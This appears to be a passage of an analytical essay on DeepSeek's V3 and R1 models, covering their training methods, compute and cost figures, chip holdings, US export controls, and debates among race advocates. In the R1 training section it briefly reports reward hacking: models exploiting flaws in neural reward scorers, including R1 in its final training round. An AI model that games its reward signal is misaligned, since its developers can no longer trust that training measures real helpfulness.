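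DeepSeek's engineers therefore sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled the work so that data moved while the chips computed. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. The export controls made the engineering harder but barely reduced the chip's speed at ordinary AI arithmetic.

### Saving memory and time

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. For each earlier token, a model keeps a "key", which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information passed to them. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers each. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

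V3 instead compresses what it needs into one short list, c, and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

c = W_down · h,  keys = W_K · c,  values = W_V · c

Here h is the layer's representation of the token, and the three W's are matrices learned in training. The list c has 512 numbers, and the model stores another 64 that encode the token's position. At two bytes per number, storing these 576 numbers for each of the 61 layers takes 70 kilobytes per token. Storing the full keys and values would take 4 megabytes.

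Other developers had already reduced this memory by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values, so their models are the fairer comparison. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model needs 516 kilobytes per token, about seven times as much as V3. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Meta's model needs 66 gigabytes, which is most of an H100's memory, and V3 needs 9. V3's smaller memory requirement did little to reduce the cost of its pretraining. It mattered more for R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write millions of long answers.

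Multi-token prediction trains V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position in a text, where an ordinary model predicts only one. A small extra module predicts the second token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model in which the extra task raised the coding score from 44.5 to 53.7 but again slightly lowered the general knowledge score, from 67.5 to 66.6. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to speed up text generation by having it guess a token ahead for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of the guesses were right, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

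The last big change was to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles a chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory the numbers take up. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different values. Developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers to fit the format's range, so one unusually large entry pushes all the others towards zero and they lose most of their precision.

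DeepSeek's engineers rescaled numbers in small groups, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. Each run of 128 activations (the numbers that pass through the network) has its own scale, as does each block of 128 by 128 parameters. The engineers also found that the H800 rounded too coarsely when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In one test with 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 per cent. They moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

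### How R1 learned to reason

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably work through a hard problem. The standard way to teach this was to train the model on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this limited models to human ways of solving problems, so they tried training a model without these solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, describes how the researchers trained V3's base model on questions with answers that software could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code against tests. The model received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nobody judged the reasoning itself. The researchers avoided using a second neural network to score the answers, because models under long training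 tend to exploit flaws in such networks. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, compares a model's answers with each other. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, which get rewards r_1 to r_16. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

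If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. The method therefore needs a base model capable enough to solve the questions at least some of the time.

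Two other terms keep training stable. One limits how far a single batch of answers can change the probability of a token. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

GRPO uses less compute than the usual method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. On a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantages were that it needed less compute and was easier to use.

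R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training, it used the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

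But R1-Zero was hard to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To make R1, the researchers started again from the base model and trained it in stages:

- They trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had produced the solutions, and people and V3 had rewritten them.
- They ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
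- They had the new model answer many more questions and kept its correct answers. These made up about 600,000 examples, to which they added 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation, and they trained the base model on all of them.
- They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The rewards for these came from neural networks, and the researchers used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because the model had started to exploit them.

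R1 therefore relied on human work as well as automatic checking, although it needed far fewer human solutions than earlier methods.

### R1's scores and the small models

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with a version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. V3's scores show how much the extra training added.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
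| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

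R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where software can check the answers. It was weaker in science and much weaker at recalling facts, because reinforcement learning on such problems does little to improve recall. It was only slightly better than V3 at real software engineering, because the tests for that work run slowly and the researchers had done little reinforcement learning on it.

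DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Some of the test questions may also have been in V3's training data, which ran to July 2024, several months after the AIME in question. The researchers had removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, but they acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. However, R1 also matched o1 in a ranking that DeepSeek did not control. On 24 January 2025, the two models shared first place with a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, in a ranking adjusted for the answers' length and formatting.

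Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It distilled them from R1 by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on the same 800,000 examples, without applying reinforcement learning to the smaller models themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they outperformed the ordinary chat versions of those open models.

This step cost very little. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so three passes over them come to about 13 billion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 6 × 32 billion × 13 billion = 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train V3. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, it would take about 1,800 H800 hours, or $3,600 at $2 an hour. One server with eight of these chips could finish in nine or ten days. Once DeepSeek had made R1 and Alibaba had made the base model, almost any university could afford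 to give a model some of R1's skill at reasoning, though nobody could have used this method to reach R1's level for the first time.

### How much compute V3 took

V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With Zhao and colleagues' more exact count of 250 billion operations per token, the total is 3.7 × 10^24.

Chip hours give a second estimate of the total training compute. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 hours for the full training, including 2.664 million for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations a second per chip, about 39 per cent of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that speed by the pretraining hours gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the count per token. The full 2.788 million hours give 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining would need 54 days on 2,048 chips,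 which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

All of these inputs come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent. Outsiders can check part of it, since anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, and the H800's speed is public. The main figure they can't check is the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many as it reported, the total would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would still be low by the standards of the time.

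Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, eleven times as many chip hours as V3. Nearly all of V3's saving came from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion. Llama also took about eleven times as many operations, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta's and DeepSeek's chips performed almost the same number per second, roughly 330 to 340 trillion each by the rule of thumb. The 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling did not make DeepSeek's chips much more productive than Meta's, although they probably kept the slow links from making them less productive.

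V3 also beat Llama on most tests in DeepSeek's own comparison of the two base models. It scored 87.1 against Llama's 84.4 on general knowledge, and 61.6 against 49.0 on mathematics. Llama scored slightly higher on a few tests of reading and factual recall.

However, the comparison with Llama 3.1 favoured DeepSeek because Meta had chosen a dense design. An and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the shift towards mixtures of experts had begun with GPT-4. If OpenAI was already using the same kind of saving, DeepSeek's advantage over the leading American laboratories was much smaller than elevenfold. Those laboratories did not publish the figures needed to check this.

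V3's compute was about a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and between a twenty-fifth and a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's executive order. The extra training for R1 added too little compute to cross either threshold. An American company could therefore have trained either model without reporting it to the government under the order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. V3 and R1 support Hooker's warning about fixed thresholds, but they do not refute the scale claim, because American models already had the same abilities.

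### What the $5.576 million covered

DeepSeek's widely cited training cost comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It was calculated by multiplying the GPU hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per H800 hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
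| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it did not pay this amount to anyone. The hourly price only converts GPU hours into dollars. At $1 an hour the total would be $2.8 million, and at $4 it would be $11.2 million. Buying the chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips would come to $61 million, before servers, network, building and electricity.

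The report says the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, but it describes some of them, which makes it possible to estimate a minimum. The tests were of load balancing, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training, each run with and without the new method on a small model and on one roughly the size of V2. By the rule of thumb, they took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the final run, or around $1 million at the same price. The estimate is rough, since some of the comparisons may have shared a baseline. It also leaves out any abandoned ideas and failed runs that DeepSeek didn't publish, and all the work on V2, which tested two of V3's main components.

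The published cost also leaves out salaries, data and some contributions from other models. V3's post-training used examples from an early version of R1, and the 5,000 hours in the table cannot include the computing time used to make that model. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately, but V3 may have learned from them and so benefited from work OpenAI had paid for.

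R1's training cost became public on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the cost listed in its supplement. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, from 512 chips running for 198 hours. R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours, and preparing the training examples took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000.

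R1 needs V3's base model, and the two training runs together cost about $5.9 million on DeepSeek's accounting. Newspapers could easily overlook this and report that a rival to o1 cost $294,000. The table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out the researchers' earlier tests of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100s. It also leaves out pay for the paper's authors, who number well over a hundred.

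At the same price of $2 an hour, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million. That is the right figure to compare with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but many commentators instead used the tens of billions that American companies were spending on data centres. Those budgets pay for buildings and chips that last for years, and the chips spend most of their time on experiments and serving customers. Race advocates soon disagreed about whether a saving of this size was remarkable or merely in line with the trend.

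A company that already knew DeepSeek's methods would have paid roughly $5.6 million to rent the hardware to repeat the final training run, provided that nothing went wrong. The figure is useful for judging how many others could follow DeepSeek, but of little use for estimating what a laboratory would have to spend to discover such methods first.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's papers show that it had about 10,000 A100s and a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Others thought it had far more. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said on television in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated 50,000, but counted all of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including the weaker versions made for China. It estimated that DeepSeek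 and High-Flyer had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with H20s making up the rest, and that the servers had cost well over $1 billion.

The two versions differ greatly in computing power, and the legal difference between them is just as important. An H20 does only about 15 per cent as many operations a second as an H100, so SemiAnalysis's mixture would have the training power of roughly 24,000 H100s, half of what Wang described.

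| Chip | Sale to China | DeepSeek's stock in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Legal until 2022 | About 10,000, in a cluster from 2021 |
| H100 | Never legal | None disclosed; 10,000 according to SemiAnalysis |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | 2,048 in the V3 cluster; 10,000 according to SemiAnalysis |
| H20 | Legal in January 2025 | None disclosed; about 30,000 according to SemiAnalysis |

The A100s were legal when High-Flyer bought them, and so were the H800s if DeepSeek bought them before October 2023, but its papers give no purchase date. Only the H100s would show that chips had reached DeepSeek in breach of the controls, and neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis published documents proving that DeepSeek had any.

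Zhao and colleagues designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. This suggests that DeepSeek was short of good chips. It does not refute SemiAnalysis, however, because the paper describes one cluster rather than all the chips the company could use.

The low cost of V3 does not refute the estimate either. A company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for experiments and customers. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, so DeepSeek could have been very well funded and still have reported the cost of its $5.6 million run truthfully.

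Training V3 also did not require any illegal chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 10,000 A100s from 2021 could in theory have done the same number of operations in about five weeks, although their slower links and lack of 8-bit arithmetic would have made training take longer in practice. A laboratory could therefore reach V3's level using only chips it had bought before the export controls.

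On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Many investors had taken the $5.6 million figure to mean that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

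## How race advocates read DeepSeek, from January 2025

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people were drawing the wrong lesson. He wrote that V3 had cost about what anyone following the field should have expected, and that its release made it more important to keep advanced chips out of China. Many race advocates soon took some version of this position. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and his argument relies on a cost he declined to give exactly, so each step needs checking.

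### Amodei's argument

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality for less. Amodei calls the size of each saving a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Most multipliers are around 1.2, but a few reach 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, apparently counting better hardware too.

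He then compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He thought V3 was weaker, by about as much as if its developers had halved their budget. The saving to expect was therefore

4^t × 2

where t is the time between the two models in years. This gives 5.7 for 9 months and 8 for 12 months. Amodei concluded that V3 would have been "on trend" at an eighth of the cost of the American models.

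DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3, so an eightfold saving would put Sonnet's cost at $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, slightly less than the trend predicts. If Amodei was also wrong about quality, and V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend would predict a saving of 2.8 to 4 times, and 5.4 times would be impressive but not revolutionary. His conclusion therefore holds even if his inputs were moderately wrong. It also refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

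Amodei expected developers to spend such savings on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much more. He expected American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions. His argument combines the performance effect with the claim that the largest investors will always want the extra capability.

Spending rose in 2025, as he expected. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend nearly 50 per cent more on chips and data centres that year than in 2024. The price of renting H100s from Amazon also jumped after DeepSeek's releases.

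But the multibillion-dollar training runs were slower to appear. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100 hour. Anthropic, at least, seems to have used the extra chips mainly for experiments and serving customers.

R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He called this a temporary "crossover point", which would end as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, which supports his claim that this stage was still cheap.

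In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero. The omission matters because R1-Zero had learned to reason from automatic checks, without worked solutions from people or a stronger model. If that method keeps working, labs behind the frontier won't have to wait for a stronger model to supply those solutions.

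In the last step of his argument, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. Several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Only well-enforced export controls, he wrote, could keep millions of chips from China. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth.

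Another comment in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that this step leaves out theft. China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately, and then American companies would not be the only ones to have them. China might still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete. Aschenbrenner had made preventing theft central to his plan seven months earlier, but Amodei's essay does not address it.

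### How fast costs were falling

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, and later researchers tried to measure it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

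The weak point is k, because estimating it required families of models that differed in size but not in method, and Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two implied efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implied 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

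The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to frontier development, gives a still higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least compute any model had needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A critic on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The critic argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

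The same objection applies to judgements about V3. It took an eleventh of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, and beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. If the compute needed falls fourfold a year, it should fall by a factor of only 1.8 in five months. V3 was about six times better than that trend when compared with Llama, but on trend when compared with Sonnet. Sonnet is the better yardstick for whether DeepSeek had overtaken the leading American laboratories, because Meta's dense design used an unusual amount of compute, but outsiders can only guess at Sonnet's compute, while they know Llama's.

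The rate also affects how long an advantage in chips lasts. The table shows the result of Amodei's calculation for each estimate, and how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs to match the leader's current model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Saving to expect from V3 | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Amodei) | 6 to 8 times | 20 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, most capable models) | 8 to 12 times | 15 months |
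| 9× (Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods) | 10 to 18 times | 13 months |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 16 to 32 times | 10 months |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 43 to 120 times | 7 months |

Faster efficiency gains make V3 less remarkable, but they also let a follower catch up sooner. A race advocate can't consistently assume a high rate to play down DeepSeek and a low one to promise a long American lead. To stay two years ahead through compute alone, the leader would need 16 times the follower's compute at Amodei's rate, and 36 times at the sixfold rate.

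These sums all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reasons to doubt this. It attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could account for up to 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose.

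If new methods behave like those two changes, the largest companies gain most from them, and DeepSeek's published techniques were worth more to OpenAI than to DeepSeek. That would strengthen Amodei's case. But the gains from the smaller transformer improvements the researchers tested, all introduced since 2017, barely depended on scale. The researchers' transformers had at most 29 million parameters, fewer than one of V3's experts, and they did not test mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test the question in larger models. So nobody has shown that the methods DeepSeek relied on favour the largest clusters.

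*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also shows that the meaning of "on trend" depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of dense transformers.

A shortage of chips may also slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress as a spillover from investment in compute. If they are right, export controls hold back China's algorithmic progress as well as its training runs, unless Chinese researchers can learn the methods from abroad.

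### Had the export controls failed?

Defenders of the controls said the restrictions had barely started. The United States introduced them in October 2022, but Heim and Huang, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, date the first real restrictions to October 2023. According to CSIS, the original rule fell short because it covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia slowed the A100's links by blowing fuses it builds into its chips to switch off defective parts, left the processing power intact, and sold the chip as the A800. With some redesign, it also turned the H100 into the H800.

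Former officials told CSIS that they had understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

*DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim and Ashley Lin wrote for RAND, argues that a quicker ban would have left DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s, which do 6.7 times less arithmetic. Pretraining V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, and keeping the original schedule would have required nearly 14,000 of them. But High-Flyer's older A100s might have been enough, so an earlier ban would have made V3 harder to train without necessarily preventing it.

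Heim and Huang also objected to judging the controls by a single training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for users, and they also use models to generate training data for the next ones. After R1, DeepSeek suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users, which is consistent with this argument. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips far more likely. Heim and Huang accept that the controls do little against uses that need few copies of a model. A chip shortage would hamper mass surveillance much more than it would hamper one person asking a dangerous question.

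Experiments need compute too, and DeepSeek's large cluster of A100s probably helped it find efficient methods. Lin and Heim think this gives American companies an advantage, because companies with more chips can try more ideas.

Defenders of the controls often quoted Liang, DeepSeek's founder, who had said that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on chips was. He also said that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much compute for the same results. Heim and Huang present this as a disadvantage in compute, and CSIS presents it as the penalty for using H800s. But the figure is weak evidence about the controls, because in Heim and Huang's own quotation Liang attributes half of the gap to less efficient use of data, which more chips would not fix.

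Amodei did not think DeepSeek had been short of chips. He accepted the report that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was a third to a half of what the major American companies had. If he was right, DeepSeek's success is little evidence of what a company with few chips can do. Lin and Heim, also race advocates, thought chips were its main constraint, which would mean that a company short of chips had come close to the frontier anyway.

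On the same day as Amodei, John Villasenor reached the opposite conclusion about the controls in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that plentiful chips reduce the pressure to use them well, while scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to invent efficient methods. He expected China to one day have both these methods and advanced chips of its own. He added that the controls cost American companies sales, and that Chinese companies could evade them by buying chips on the black market or renting them abroad.

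The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) grants that the controls forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but argues that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 per cent of their computing resources. RAND adds that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. CSIS concedes that the H800's limits influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but says that every leading laboratory was already trying to become more efficient.

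DeepSeek's history fits the CSIS account best. High-Flyer's engineers were already economising on hardware in 2021, before the export controls existed. The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of V3's saving and would have been attractive on any chip.

Villasenor's point about lost sales was also weak at the time. Nvidia could sell every AI chip it could get made, so the chips China could not buy went to other customers, usually American ones. The controls could therefore help American laboratories even if they did nothing to slow Chinese research.

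Rhodium Group also questioned the race case, but on financial grounds. It agreed that efficient algorithms complement large clusters, but doubted that the clusters would earn back their cost. OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and DeepSeek had matched its reasoning model within months at a far lower price. Amodei had said that only a company's financial resources limit how much it reinvests, and those resources depend on investors who expect to profit before competitors catch up. CSIS raised a similar worry, comparing AI to a drug industry without patents, in which one company pays for the research and others sell cheap copies.

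Rhodium also doubted that the controls would stop China from making its own chips. Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the machines in Chinese factories, and the share of Huawei's AI processors that came off the production line working had reportedly risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. Rhodium pointed out that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had a business interest in restricting Chinese competitors. That interest is a reason to want figures from someone other than Amodei, though it does not make his arithmetic wrong.

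### Compute in the plans that followed

Strategists who wrote after R1 kept compute at the centre of their plans. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Alexandr Wang, one of its three authors, had said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. The nonproliferation part begins with "compute security", which covers export controls and safeguards in the chips' firmware. The competitiveness part calls for making AI chips.

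The deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This plan doesn't need a two-year lead, because it assumes that rivals are strong enough to threaten each other. A capable Chinese laboratory therefore does little to undermine it. But rivals have to find a project before they can sabotage it, and efficient training makes projects harder to find. The plan therefore still depends on the scale claim, though it relies less on the lead claim than Aschenbrenner's plan did.

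The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included estimates of China's computing power. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The two or three largest American developers would each use 15 to 20 per cent of the stock. China would keep a share of about 12 per cent, but it would pool most of its chips in one national project.

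AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins* in reply to readers who thought its scenario underestimated China. It says that "it all comes down to compute", and puts the US share of advanced chips in 2024 at 75 per cent and China's at 15. In the scenario, China's national project gets 10 per cent of the world's compute, and China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. AI Futures Project would prefer the two countries to stop racing and agree on rules, but it advises anyone who cares about winning to enforce the chip controls.

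Calculating how far a follower trails the leader gives nearly the same result. If the American leader has 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese project, and efficiency rises fourfold a year, the Chinese project is 3.5 to 6 months behind.

However, the same arithmetic does not fit DeepSeek. AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1 per cent of the world's compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent. At a rate of fourfold a year, DeepSeek would have been 14 to 20 months behind, but Amodei put V3 only 7 to 10 months behind American models, and R1 followed o1 by four months. A rate of 16-fold, the low end of MIRI's range, would give a lag of 7 to 10 months. So would a slower rate combined with talented engineers or training data from American models. One laboratory is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, but DeepSeek's share of compute was a poor guide to its lag.

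*Why America Wins* plays down this problem by saying that DeepSeek's real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion than to $6 million. But the larger number matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent on servers, not the cost of training one model.

China's share may also be smaller than the scenario assumed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, puts it at about 5 per cent in H100 equivalents and 11.5 per cent by electrical power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. If China pooled two-thirds of the 5 per cent measured in H100 equivalents, it would have between a quarter and a sixth of the American leader's compute and would be 13 to 16 months behind at Amodei's rate. A much shorter lag would mean that something other than compute was keeping China close.

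### Could anything have proved the race advocates wrong?

Amodei's claim about the trend could have been proved wrong. If V3 had matched Sonnet at a fiftieth of the cost, a fourfold trend could not plausibly have explained it. His claim about chips is harder to test, as his company's later writing shows.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* called the export controls "incredibly successful", while conceding that American models were perhaps only several months ahead. It credited Chinese laboratories with talent, but said they had stayed close mainly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and by distilling American models on a large scale. In January 2025, Amodei had taken no position on distillation and had accepted DeepSeek's own account of its training.

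On this account, a growing lag would show that the controls work, and a short one that they have loopholes. Either result would support tighter controls, so the length of the lag alone cannot refute the argument.

The explanation can still be tested. Smuggling and foreign rental leave evidence, and prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The role of distillation would be clearer if a laboratory repeated DeepSeek's published methods with clean data and got a much weaker model. The strongest evidence against the race advocates would be a Chinese company that stayed within a few months of the frontier for several releases, using only legal or Chinese chips and no American outputs. The race advocates also can't appeal to delay indefinitely. The Foundation for American Innovation says that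 new chips take two to three years to develop and reach users, so controls that closed the main loophole in October 2023 should have been having a noticeable effect by late 2026.

Race advocates also made predictions that later results can check.

| Prediction | Who and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only for a short time can several companies produce good reasoning models | Amodei, January 2025 | Many companies keep up as spending on reinforcement learning grows |
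| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything most likely arrives in 2026 or 2027 and needs millions of chips | Amodei, January 2025 | It arrives with far fewer chips, or has not arrived by the end of 2027 |
| DeepSeek falls much further behind American companies in chips | Amodei, January 2025 | The gap stays at two or three times |
| Chinese chips cannot compete with American ones "any time soon" | Amodei, January 2025 | Huawei approaches Nvidia in quality and output |
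| Models at the level of the 2024 frontier spread by default | Foundation for American Innovation, January 2025 | Only a few companies can make them |
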